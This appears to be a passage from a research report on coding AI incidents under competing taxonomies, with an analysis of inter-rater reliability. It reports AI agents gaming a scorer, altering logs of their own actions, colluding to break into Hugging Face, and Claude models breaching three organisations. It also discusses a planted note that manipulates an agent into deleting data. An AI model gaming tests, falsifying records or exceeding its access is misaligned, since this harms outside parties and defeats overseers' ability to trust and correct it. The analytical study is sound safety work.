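OpenAI changed its description as it learned more. The title of its first disclosure, published on 21 July, refers to a "security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026). By 26 August, the company was describing "misaligned behavior" and listing four patterns of misalignment: cheating to obtain rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The last two involve relations between agents, so they are closer to DeepMind's structural risk than the label "misalignment" suggests.

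A developer gains little by calling its own model misaligned, so the admission deserves some weight. But the label also gives the company a convenient way to limit the damage. OpenAI stresses that the main model was a research prototype it never meant to release, and adds that the set-up in its products can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Readers could conclude that the problem lay in one unusual model that no longer runs. The decision to let the tests continue gets less attention, although OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response and says it is reviewing its procedures separately.

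Outsiders put more emphasis on the role of people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opens with the company's failure to act on those signs. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on how the security team responded, as might be expected from a security advisory firm. Both readings fit the record of 27 June and 5 July, but neither matches any of DeepMind's labels. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses the word "accidental", which is accurate for OpenAI's staff because none of them meant to attack anyone. A coder who applied the word to the agents would choose the label "mistake" without good reason.

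OpenAI and its investigators also differ about the motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had an AI system tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer and 89 with an interest in solutions or other agents' past attempts, and it judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60. Wijk and colleagues had no time to inspect the tags in detail. The label is the same either way, because both are ways to pass the test without doing the task. The motive matters more for prevention, because hiding the answers better might not have kept away agents that were interested in the scorer.

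### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The tests had been misconfigured.

**test staff → Claude models → intrusions → three organisations**

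DeepMind's "mistake" label is about the AI system's ignorance, so coders have to decide whether it applies by looking at what the models knew. A coder who reads "misconfigured" will be tempted to choose "mistake" because a person made one, but the person's error doesn't support the label, even if the label turns out to be right.

If the models believed the three organisations' systems were part of the exercise, they lacked a crucial fact and "mistake" fits. If a model recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and continued in order to finish its task, the case resembles the Hugging Face incident and the label should be "misalignment".

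The incident could also fall in between. A model might have had instructions that everything it could reach was part of the test. If it then noticed a real company's name, it would have had a reason to continue, but the instructions would have misrepresented its designers' wishes. Anthropic would disapprove of the result but might not disapprove of the reasoning, and whether a reason counts as intrinsic depends on the designers' disapproval. The missing facts are therefore the exact wording of the task and any point in the logs where a model considered whether its target was real.

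The configuration error itself fits none of the four areas. Whoever made it presumably didn't want to harm outsiders, which rules out misuse. Misalignment and mistake concern only what the AI system knew. The harm isn't structural if a correct configuration would have prevented it. The manager who ignored a warning in the hospital case was similarly hard to place, but he knew of the danger. An honest slip by a careful person fits the scheme even less well, although such slips are among the most common ways technical systems do damage.

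The labels could diverge further depending on how an editor divides the case. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, three victims can justify three records if sources document each separately. One model may have recognised a real company while another didn't. A single configuration error could then produce one record labelled "misalignment" and another labelled "mistake", and a search for either label would miss part of the case. A coder can't rule this out without knowing which model entered which organisation.

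Anthropic has an interest in the configuration being the cause, because a faulty set-up is embarrassing but easy to correct, whereas a model that knowingly attacks a bystander would worry the company's customers. Anadolu Agency's headline attributes the breach to the Claude models. Both explanations can be true, since a bad configuration can give a model an opportunity that it knows it should not take. But OpenAI emphasised misalignment when it described a broadly similar event. A database that took its categories from the companies' own wording could classify the two cases very differently before anyone had compared what the agents knew.

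### Which doubts the transcripts removed

In July a coder could defend labelling the Hugging Face case a "mistake" on the ground that the agents didn't know they were attacking a real company without permission. Since 26 August, the transcripts have made that label very hard to defend on that ground. The investigators could also trace almost any message on the board to the agent that wrote it, so there is now little doubt that the assignments came from agents and not from a person at OpenAI. The motive is clearer than it was, but it is still known only approximately.

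These findings come from an investigation that OpenAI restricted. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning, could redact any other non-public information, and chose the period the investigation covered. Fortune (2026) gives that period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say that it began on 26 June, but that virtually every transcript they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own account is therefore the main source for what staff saw in May and how they handled the alert of 27 June, and the public has learned far less about the decisions of the people in charge of the agents than about what the agents decided.

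The transcripts aren't entirely reliable either, because agents had altered the recorded output of their own actions in about 7% of them. The alterations the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The investigators saw no sign that anyone had hidden something larger, but they couldn't rule it out.

Some disagreements didn't shrink. Two coders who have read every message on the board can still disagree about whether an agent that gives orders is a "user", whether 700 copies of a model are one system or 700, and whether the advice to let a test continue belongs in the label. Coders need a codebook to settle these questions.

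Logs of the same quality would help a good deal with the other three cases. They could show whether any Claude agent doubted the spies' story, whether the models in Anthropic's tests recognised a real company, and what the Replit agent had read about the database. If the Replit agent had read nothing to suggest that its commands would reach live data, the coder would have the fact she was missing but still wouldn't know which of DeepMind's two definitions of misalignment to apply.

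## How other classification schemes code the same cases

Coders might disagree about the hospital's backups because DeepMind wrote its four areas for another purpose, or because delegation chains are hard to classify under any scheme. Coding the same events under other schemes helps to tell these explanations apart. Three variants of the case are enough, because each raised a different dispute. The variant with the dropped rule raised a dispute about pooled knowledge, the one with the planted note about who counts as a "user", and the one with the two deleted copies about which changes would have prevented the harm.

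### Who caused the harm, and whether anyone expected it

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a scheme that records cause and intent separately. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, developed it to sort risks from earlier frameworks, and the current version covers 1,725 risks from 74 of them. A coder picks exactly one value in each of three fields:

| Field | Values |
|---|---|
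| Entity | *Human*: a human decision or action caused the risk. *AI*: a decision or action by an AI system caused it. *Other*: it arose from interaction between humans and AI, or the cause is ambiguous or unspecified. |
| Intent | *Intentional*: the risk was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. *Unintentional*: it was an unexpected outcome. *Other*: the source doesn't make the intent clear. |
| Timing | *Pre-deployment*, *post-deployment*, or *other* if the risk spans both phases or the source gives no clear time. |

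According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language-model pipeline built by the company Arcola AI assigns the labels. In the Initiative's *Incident Overview*, about half of the incidents are labeled "intentional" and 2% are labeled "pre-deployment".

These fields fill one gap in DeepMind's scheme. None of its four areas describes what the manager who ignored a warning or the person who misconfigured Anthropic's tests did, but both cases fit "human, unintentional". Intent depends on what the person expected to happen, not what they wanted. If the manager had known that the agent was certain to delete the hospital's files, a coder could record "intentional" even if he regretted the loss.

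The dispute over the dropped rule also disappears, because a coder doesn't have to decide whether the agents' knowledge counts separately or together. The orchestrator left out the rule, the storage agent deleted the files, and no one expected the hospital to lose its scans, so the code is "AI, unintentional, post-deployment". But the same three values fit the letter from the furniture shop and probably the Replit deletion, so they are little help in deciding what to fix.

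"Intentional" can't replace DeepMind's "knowingly" either. One example of an unintentional risk in the AI Incident Database's description of the taxonomy is a system that inadvertently develops biases from incomplete training data. DeepMind would probably call a loan model with such a bias misaligned, because the cause of the harm is inside the model. Converting every "AI, unintentional" record to "mistake" would therefore misclassify such cases.

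The planted note is harder to code than the dropped rule. One coder can record "human, intentional" because a person wrote the note to destroy the scans. Another can record "AI, unintentional" because the storage agent deleted the scans without expecting harm. A third can choose "other" for the entity because the harm needed both the person's note and the agent's response.

The two fields can also combine misleadingly, because the definitions don't require the goal in the intent field to belong to the entity in the first field. A coder could choose "AI" because the agent deleted the files and "intentional" because the outsider wanted them gone. The case would then look to someone searching the database as if the AI system had meant to do harm.

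### How much "human" and "other" can cover

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) criticises schemes based on entity and intent as incomplete and too broad, because they don't distinguish AI algorithms, developers and the organisations that adopt a system. Its own scheme, based on 202 privacy and ethics incidents, has 13 incident types across four stages of a system's life, with separate fields for causes and responsible entities. The criticism applies to the backup case, where "human" could mean the manager, the outsider, or an engineer at the storage agent's vendor, and each would need a different response.

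"Other" has the opposite problem, because almost any delegation chain involves interaction between humans and AI. Slattery and colleagues put 21% of the risks they coded in this category, but a July 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database's classifications has only 8 of 988 incidents in it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because descriptions of possible risks are often vaguer than reports of events, and the database's older definition of "other" doesn't mention interaction. But coders who applied the new definition literally could move many agent incidents from "AI" and "human" to "other".

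Timing makes no difference in the three variants, since the agents were all in ordinary use, but it would matter for the Hugging Face break-in. The database's description counts a system as deployed when end users have it, not just its developers. Most of the agents in the break-in ran on an unreleased research model, which suggests "pre-deployment", but some ran on a model that OpenAI sells. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is often unclear because developers now deploy, monitor and retrain models in repeated cycles.

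### A place for the planted note

The AI Incident Database's guide settles the dispute over the outsider more directly. Atherton and McGregor give a typical mechanism for each of their three lenses:

- *Misuse*: a person or organisation intentionally uses AI to cause or facilitate harm. A deepfake scam is an example, even if the tool that made the deepfake worked as designed.
- *Failure*: a system produces, omits or does something harmful "contrary to the intended task or reasonable expectations", as when a legal drafting tool invents a precedent and a lawyer files it in court.
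- *Security*: an attacker exploits a vulnerability or an "unsafe permission structure", as when someone manipulates a support chatbot into handing over an account.

The planted note fits the security lens whether or not the outsider is a user. The storage agent could delete irreplaceable files based on an unsigned text file, which is a fair example of an unsafe permission structure. The misuse lens also fits, and a coder could add the failure lens if the agent should have checked the note. Atherton and McGregor let the lenses overlap, so the coder doesn't have to choose between them. However, adding up the totals for each lens will count some incidents more than once.

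In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) use a stricter version of the same idea. They asked whether companies' filings with the US securities regulator warn investors about the kinds of harm the companies' AI systems later cause. They collected 9,001 incidents dated from January 2016 to September 2026 from three public databases, and could compare 1,901 of them with filings from before and after the incident.

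Their codebook includes a field for the relation between the harm and the system's intended purpose. It has three values:

- *Within purpose*: someone used the system for what it is evidently for. This includes harm from its errors, bias or design.
- *Misuse*: someone used it in a way that doesn't accord with that purpose, even if it worked as designed. The coder also records whether the deployer, a user or a third party did so.
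- *Unclear*: the source doesn't show how anyone used the system. A coder can't choose this value merely because nobody stated the purpose.

A coder judges the use that led to the harm, not whether the system worked or whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. Allmendinger and colleagues treat foreseeability as a legal question. They also warn against copying a database's entry for a system's purpose, because in misuse cases it often records the misuser's goal.

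Under these rules, the planted note is misuse by a third party, which the codebook describes as "an attacker or fraudster acting on or through the system", so the coder doesn't have to stretch the word "user". The dropped rule and the two deleted copies are both within purpose, since people were using storage agents to manage storage. This is easy to code, but it gives the same code to two incidents that failed in quite different ways.

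The case of the dishonest manager is still hard to classify. He ordered savings, which was the agents' purpose, but he used the agents to do harm, so "misuse" fits. The coder must then decide whether he acted as a user or on behalf of the deployer. He used his company's system under its authority, but his motive was personal and his employer presumably didn't share it.

### Attacking a system or attacking with it

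Allmendinger and colleagues also assign each incident one of 24 risk types from a second MIT taxonomy, which sorts risks by area. Two of these types fit the planted note. One covers attacks on an AI system itself and includes prompt injection among its examples. The other covers the use of AI to attack other systems. The outsider did both, because he manipulated the storage agent to destroy the hospital's data.

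The codebook has rules for close calls, which coders apply in a fixed order. The first rule says that if a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, the case belongs in the group for malicious actors, which favours the second type. A later rule assigns an attack on an AI system to the security type, even if data leaks as a result. Applied strictly in order, the rules seem to put the note under malicious use.

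In the same study, however, Allmendinger and colleagues assigned the security type to a real incident in which hackers deliberately exploited an AI assistant to do harm. In April 2026, the hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to let them take over Instagram accounts. The planted note is similar enough that security is probably the intended type, but a coder needs this example as well as the rules to reach that answer.

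The argument about "users" can reappear when coders name the deployer. The AI Incident Database lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, since its deployer field can include anyone who intentionally used the system. Allmendinger and colleagues list only Meta, because they follow the European Union's AI Act and look for the party with authority over the system. Two databases could therefore both classify this incident as an attack, but a search for incidents with Meta as the sole deployer would find it in only one of them.

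An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, coded every incident, and a smaller one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a 10% sample. Allmendinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across the labels, kappa between Opus and a human coder was 0.92 on 100 incidents. Between the two models, it was 0.88 to 0.90 for risk type and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, depending on the run.

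These figures are high, but the study's methods section gives none for the purpose-and-misuse field. Agreement across all incidents is also weak evidence of agreement on rare cases such as long delegation chains. The 1,901 matched incidents are a poor sample for estimating how common misuse is, because malicious actors and misuse account for 43% of the full collection but only 8% of the matched incidents. The gap arises partly because many reports of such harms name no company whose filings could be checked.

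### Technical causes of the dropped rule

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy focuses on engineering and leaves out intent. Pittaras and McGregor presented it as early work in their 2023 paper, *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. Coders record the system's goal, how its developers built it, and the technical causes of the failure.

The worked example is a Facebook translation that turned an Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew and led Israeli police to arrest the man who had posted it. The system's goal was translation, its methods included a neural network, and the possible causes of the failure included biased data and too little training data. News reports seldom state such causes, so the annotator looks up earlier incidents in which systems had the same goal, uses them to infer the likely methods, and then uses both to infer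 the likely causes.

For the dropped rule, she could record two causes, because the taxonomy allows several: the loss of a constraint during summarisation, and a storage agent that didn't ask before an irreversible deletion. She could mark the first cause as "known" if she has the text of the summary, or "potential" if she doesn't.

Annotators can add new tags as technology changes, which matters for agents because they hardly featured in the incidents of 2023. But one annotator could tag a problem "context loss" and another could tag the same problem "poor delegation", and a search for one would miss incidents filed under the other until somebody merged the tags. Inferring causes from similar incidents is also risky, because an early misdiagnosis can influence how annotators diagnose later cases.

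Pittaras and McGregor treat strong disagreement among annotators as a sign that the system and its failure are hard to diagnose. That seems right for the dropped rule when nobody has the summary. It is less convincing for the planted note, where two annotators may understand the technical failure and disagree only about who is to blame. The taxonomy has no field for disagreement about blame, and it can't distinguish the dishonest manager from the honest one because the agents behaved identically for both.

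Allmendinger and colleagues address deletions more directly. Their close-call rules list "an agent deleting files" as an example of a system that lacks capability or robustness. However, two neighbouring risk types also fit the dropped rule. One covers a system that acts against its users' intent in pursuit of an objective, and the other covers harm from interaction between several agents. The example supports the capability type, but the rules don't explain when an interaction between agents should take priority.

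Coders must also choose between the first and last failure when they record the supplier of the component involved. The codebook defines that component as "the part of the system that the harm acted through or that failed". In the dropped-rule variant, the harm acted through the storage agent, but the orchestrator's summary failed first. If different companies supplied the storage agent and the orchestrator, coders who emphasise different halves of the definition will name different companies.

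### Dividing structural risk

DeepMind's "structural" label covers everything from slow political change to agents that empty a supplier's shelves in ten minutes. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues make a finer distinction for groups of AI agents, based on the agents' goals and on whether people would want them to cooperate:

- *Miscoordination*: agents with compatible goals fail to work together.
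- *Conflict*: agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- *Collusion*: agents cooperate when people need them not to.

The two deleted copies are a good example of miscoordination. Both organisations were content for either copy to survive, so the agents had no reason to compete over which one to keep. They only needed a way to agree, such as a rule that the hospital always keeps its copy. The saline shortage is closer to conflict, because the hospitals' agents were competing for the same stock and each agent's extra orders made the shortage worse for the others. The Hugging Face case looks like collusion, because the agents cooperated effectively on an attack that their instructions ruled out.

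These labels point to different remedies. Miscoordinated agents need better communication or shared rules, competing buyers may need limits on their orders, and agents that collude may need less communication. Calling all three cases structural could therefore lead a developer to make one worse. With these labels, the coder also doesn't have to decide how slow a harm must be or whether one change would have prevented it.

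The coder still has to decide what each agent was trying to achieve. If the hospital's agent had hurried to delete its copy so that the company would be left paying for storage, the same two deletions would look more like conflict. The three categories don't replace misalignment, because a misaligned agent can collude. The planted note fits none of them, because the outsider was a person and the storage agent acted alone.

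Slattery and colleagues found multi-agent risks in only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed. Their current list of risk types includes these risks, but the older version described on the AI Incident Database's site has 23 types, none of which is for multi-agent risks. A coder using the older list would have to classify the two deletions under another type, probably a lack of capability or robustness.

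### The three variants compared

The table includes both fields from Allmendinger and colleagues because they lead to different disputes. The technical causes listed are examples, since annotators can write their own tags.

| Scheme | Orchestrator dropped the rule | Outsider planted a note | Two agents deleted two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's four areas | Mistake or misalignment | Misuse if outsiders are users; otherwise mistake | Structural risk or two mistakes |
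| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional | Human, intentional; AI, unintentional; or entity "other" | AI, unintentional; human, unintentional if the instructions were the main cause; or entity "other" |
| Atherton and McGregor's lenses | Failure | Security and misuse, perhaps also failure | Failure |
| Pittaras and McGregor's technical causes | Constraint lost in a summary; no check before deletion | Agent trusted an unverified file | Agents relied on outdated inventories |
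| Allmendinger and colleagues: purpose | Within purpose | Misuse by a third party | Within purpose |
| Allmendinger and colleagues: risk type | Lack of capability, or multi-agent risk | Security, or use of AI for an attack | Multi-agent risk, or lack of capability |
| Hammond and colleagues' categories | Miscoordination | None | Miscoordination |

Coders disagree about whether an outsider is a user mainly because of DeepMind's wording, and a separate category for attackers removes the problem. DeepMind's wording also causes much of the disagreement about what an agent knew. Atherton and McGregor's "failure" label covers both misalignment and mistakes, so coders who disagree about what the storage agent knew can still agree that something failed. However, a developer can't tell from that label whether to retrain the model or give it better information.

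Most of the schemes still require coders to choose a cause. Under DeepMind's areas, a coder must decide whether the storage agent knew about the rule. Under the MIT taxonomy, she must decide whether the human or the AI was the main cause, and coders again disagree about the planted note. Evidence about what the agent knew won't settle this disagreement, because coders may all agree that the agent was deceived and still disagree about whether the deceiver or the agent was the main cause.

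In the case of the two deleted copies, a coder could choose "AI" because two agents acted on old information, or "human" because people wrote two instructions that were safe separately but dangerous together. The MIT definitions also allow "other" for the combination, but that code covers cases with an unknown cause too, so a well-understood interaction and an unexplained deletion could get the same code.

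### One label or several fields

A single label is easy to count and to explain to people who don't work with the database. It also forces a coder to decide what matters most. But for the planted note, the coder must choose between the outsider's intent and the agent's weakness, even though both apply and each requires a response from a different person.

Aviation accident investigators often avoid this choice. Ezell and colleagues describe the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels, including organisational influences and unsafe supervision. In the case of the manager who ignored a warning, an investigator could record the deletion itself and also record the pressure to meet Friday's deadline at one level and the missing approval step at another.

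Sidhu and colleagues similarly argue for using several taxonomies together. They argue that conflicting legal definitions eventually need to be reconciled because they determine who has to report an incident, but that taxonomies can coexist if they answer different questions. Two coders who seem to disagree may have answered different questions, one about why an incident happened and the other about what harm it caused. Recording cause and harm in separate fields shows when this has happened.

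Detailed fields are also more useful for analysis, because analysts can merge categories later but can't recover distinctions that coders never recorded. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings never mentioned the relevant risk type for 98% of harms to the information environment, democratic processes or the distribution of power. When they repeated the comparison with seven broad areas instead of 24 types, the figure fell to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as a warning about damage to public information.

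More fields also create more opportunities to disagree. If two coders agree 90% of the time on each of three fields, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three only about 73% of the time, and with five fields, about 59%. This is a problem for anyone searching for an exact combination, such as "human, unintentional, post-deployment", but much less so for someone who needs only one field.

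Using several fields to code a delegation chain is worthwhile if each field makes clear whom it describes. The MIT taxonomy has separate fields for entity and intent but allows only one value in each, although a chain may include a malicious outsider, a deceived agent and a careless manager. If a reader can't tell whose intent was coded, splitting one label into two fields doesn't help much.

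## How far coders agree on cause and intent

Researchers test a codebook by having two or more coders label the same incidents separately, then comparing the labels before the coders discuss them. The level of agreement is called inter-rater reliability. For DeepMind's four areas, it would show how much a count of "misalignment" incidents depends on who did the labelling.

### An invented example with 100 incidents

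Suppose coders A and B both classify the same 100 incidents, choosing one of the four labels for each. This table groups the incidents by coder A's label in the rows and coder B's in the columns.

| Coder A's label | B: misuse | B: misalignment | B: mistake | B: structural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| Misalignment | 2 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 25 |
| Mistake | 2 | 9 | 20 | 4 | 35 |
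| Structural | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 22 | 35 | 13 | 100 |

The coders agree on the incidents along the diagonal, which add up to 24 + 10 + 20 + 4 = 58, so observed agreement is 0.58. Some of this agreement would have occurred by chance. Each coder chose misuse for 30% of the incidents. If they had assigned labels at random but used each label at the same rate, both would have chosen misuse for 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%, of the incidents. The same calculation gives 5.5% for misalignment (0.25 × 0.22), 12.25% for mistake (0.35 × 0.35) and 1.3% for structural risk (0.10 × 0.13). These add up to a chance agreement of 0.2805.

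Cohen's kappa takes the agreement that the coders achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

**kappa = (0.58 − 0.2805) ÷ (1 − 0.2805) = 0.42**

Kappa falls below 0 if the coders match less often than chance would predict.

A single kappa can't show where the disagreements are. Of the 42 incidents on which A and B differ, 19 are cases that one of them called misalignment and the other a mistake. Merging those two labels raises kappa to 0.59. Asking only whether each incident is misuse raises it to 0.71, but the other three labels do much worse when tested in the same way:

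| Question | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the four labels? | 0.58 | 0.281 | 0.42 |
| Which label, with misalignment and mistake merged? | 0.77 | 0.445 | 0.59 |
| Misuse or not? | 0.88 | 0.580 | 0.71 |
| Mistake or not? | 0.70 | 0.545 | 0.34 |
| Structural or not? | 0.85 | 0.796 | 0.26 |
| Misalignment or not? | 0.73 | 0.640 | 0.25 |

These coders' labels would be a fair guide to which incidents involve misuse but a poor one for misalignment. Only 10 incidents were labelled misalignment by both coders, although coder A used the label 25 times and coder B 22 times. The similar totals therefore don't show how often the coders disagreed about individual incidents.

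### Small samples and rare labels

The kappa of 0.42 is an estimate of how the two coders would do on a much larger set of similar incidents. A simple formula for large samples gives its standard error: take the square root of 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100, then divide by 1 − 0.2805. The result is 0.069, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.55. With the same proportions but only 10 incidents, the interval runs from about 0 to 0.84. The coders could be guessing, or they could be very good. (The formula is unreliable for a sample that small, but no formula can get much out of 10 incidents.)

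Rare labels cause a different problem, because kappa can be low even when coders usually agree. In the invented example, A and B agree 85% of the time on whether an incident is structural, but kappa is only 0.26. Both seldom use the label, so most of their agreement is on incidents that neither labels structural.

If a label is rarer still, a single incident can change kappa a lot. Suppose each coder calls just 2 of the 100 incidents structural. If they pick different incidents, they agree on 96 of the 100 and kappa is slightly below 0. If they share one pick, they agree on 98 and kappa rises to 0.49. Structural incidents are probably rare in databases, because the rules for admitting incidents exclude most slow and diffuse harms. Researchers would therefore learn little about agreement on that label from a random sample of records, and would have to add structural candidates on purpose.

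In *The CASE Framework* (2026), a paper on controls for companies' AI agents, two models from different providers coded 363 incidents that might have involved agents. They agreed on 91% of the incidents, differing on only 32, but kappa was much lower, at 0.643. Those two figures imply that the models would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two coders who have both labelled everything. Real projects often have more coders than that, and some of them skip incidents. Krippendorff's alpha allows for both, and it starts from disagreement:

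**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

Alpha estimates chance agreement by pooling all coders' labels instead of keeping separate proportions for each coder. The 100 invented incidents have 200 labels: 60 misuse, 47 misalignment, 70 mistake and 23 structural risk. Two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ 72.3% of the time. The coders differed on 42% of incidents, so alpha is 1 − (0.42 ÷ 0.723), or 0.42. Kappa is the same to two decimal places, as is usual when two coders use the labels in similar proportions.

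With three coders, alpha is more useful than Cohen's kappa because it gives one figure for the whole group, while kappa needs one for each pair. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests when AI agents should ask before acting. Three annotators read 156 scenarios and chose whether the agent should act, ask, request or refuse. Kappa was 0.41, 0.42 and 0.48 for the three pairs, and alpha was 0.44. Alpha rose to 0.54 when the only question was whether the agent should act, so the annotators agreed more on whether to hold the agent back than on why. Their confidence ratings did not help show who was right. One annotator gave the top rating to 155 of the 156 answers, while another averaged 3.3 out of 5, and those two chose the same response 65% of the time.

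Researchers use different conventions to decide whether agreement is high enough. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) follows Landis and Koch's scale, on which a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate" and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains Krippendorff's stricter convention, which requires an alpha above 0.80 for firm conclusions and allows only tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80. The invented coders' 0.42 is therefore "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low for even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's convention. The stricter convention suits incident databases better because people use their totals to decide which problems deserve money and attention.

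### Two coders can agree and both be wrong

Kappa and alpha measure how much coders agree, not whether they are correct. Suppose coders had to choose "misuse" whenever someone used the system to attack another person, and "mistake" in every other case. Two coders would hardly ever disagree, so kappa would be close to 1, but the database would contain no cases of misalignment even if some had occurred.

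Coders can also agree because the same source misled them both. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that between July and September 2026 Anthropic changed its explanation of what caused its models' break-ins. Two coders who relied on the July explanation could therefore have agreed on a label that neither would defend in September.

Agreement between models calls for the same caution, because the two Claude models that coded incidents for Allmendinger and colleagues may share tendencies in interpreting text that a person wouldn't have. Of the fields with published agreement figures in that study, the closest to a question about cause recorded whether the harm arose in the system's capabilities, in its interaction with people or in its wider effects on society. The two models' kappa on that field was 0.73 to 0.80 over three runs.

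### The MIT tracker's pilot

The MIT tracker uses a language model to classify incidents, and its staff ran a pilot to compare the model with people. In the pilot, which MIT published on 30 June 2026, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the raw reports on 10 incidents and classified each one. They followed the same instructions as the models and could use no outside information. The sample had one incident from each of MIT's seven risk domains, plus one more from each of the three most common domains. Afterwards the reviewers discussed their differences and agreed on a label for every item.

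For questions with ordered answers, MIT used a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. If two reviewers rate the severity of a harm 2 and 3, the penalty is smaller than if they rate it 1 and 4. Even with this partial credit, weighted kappa was only 0.31 for severity. It was 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, but these cover ten types of harm in each of 10 incidents, so they are a much weaker sample than ratings of 100 separate incidents. The risk level figure is based on 10 ratings.

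Weighted kappa doesn't suit DeepMind's labels, because "mistake" is no nearer to "misuse" than "structural" is. The same is true of the tracker's causal fields (entity, intent and timing). For these, MIT used the percentage of 30 judgements on which the two reviewers matched. The text of the update doesn't state that percentage, although it is the pilot's most relevant result on cause and intent. It can't have been very high, because all eight models "comfortably" exceeded it.

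MIT concludes that the causal fields were the easiest of the five tasks for the models. That doesn't show that the labels are easy, because the models faced an easier test than the reviewers. Each model's score measured its agreement with the consensus, while each reviewer's score measured agreement with the other reviewer.

Suppose the reviewers gave the same answer on 21 of the 30 judgements. They settled the other nine by discussion, choosing reviewer A's answer on five and reviewer B's on four. Reviewer A then matches the consensus on 26 judgements and reviewer B on 25. A model that matches the consensus on 24 beats the human baseline of 21 but does worse than either reviewer. A fair comparison would score each reviewer's first answers against labels that other people had agreed on.

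The percentages also don't account for chance. Only about 2% of the incidents in the tracker are labelled "pre-deployment", so a model could probably get nearly all ten timing answers, a third of the 30 judgements, right without reading the reports. The baseline combines timing with entity and intent, so it doesn't show how often the reviewers agreed about intent, the hardest of the three to judge from a news story.

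Four of the eight models at first agreed with the consensus on risk level under the AI Act less than chance would predict. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on every task. But it was tested on the same 10 incidents that had prompted the changes, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones. MIT plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check this.

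The pilot also tested whether models gave the same answers when they classified an incident three times. Opus 4.6 did so in 94% of cases and Haiku 4.5 in 69%. Consistency makes the tracker's output more stable, but it doesn't show that the answers are correct.

The first version of the tool was checked less rigorously, through spot-checks. From these, Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. He had the model rate severity from a structured summary of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to some misclassifications. According to the tracker's site, the current tool agrees with the expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is a modest claim for severity, on which the two experts in the pilot agreed poorly. MIT describes the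 trends as only indicative.

### Improper use and malicious use

Much better evidence on human coders comes from Jiao and colleagues, who coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children and AI, most of them from the OECD's monitor. Two coders independently labelled a random sample of 150 before discussing them. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, meaning how the system or the people around it went wrong. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag on incidents where the worst harm was plausible but unconfirmed.

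The coders agreed more on what harm occurred than on what caused it. This seems natural, because a news story usually describes the harm in its first paragraph and may never mention the cause. Jiao and colleagues treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional, because the agreement score of 0.67 for failure modes is at the bottom of Krippendorff's range for tentative conclusions.

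Coders agreed least on two distinctions. The first was between breaking the norms of a setting, such as a school, and breaking a rule or regulation. These two failure modes account for 398 and 227 incidents, nearly half of the collection, so the disagreement affects the study's main results. The second was between improper and malicious use. DeepMind's definition of misuse depends on a similar distinction.

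The coders gave each incident only one failure mode, the one closest to the harm. One worked example shows how hard that choice can be. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure and noted that nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded. The missing check came after the false alarm and was arguably closer to the harm, so a coder who applied the rule strictly could have chosen "inadequate oversight", which is also on the list of failure modes.

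### Two studies with near-perfect agreement

Coders agreed far better than this in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a study by three Microsoft employees of 156 serious incidents in a service that runs AI models for customers. Two raters first labelled about a fifth of the incidents with a draft rulebook, settled their differences and revised the rules. Five engineers then divided the full set among themselves. When the team independently relabelled 31 of the incidents, kappa was 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1).

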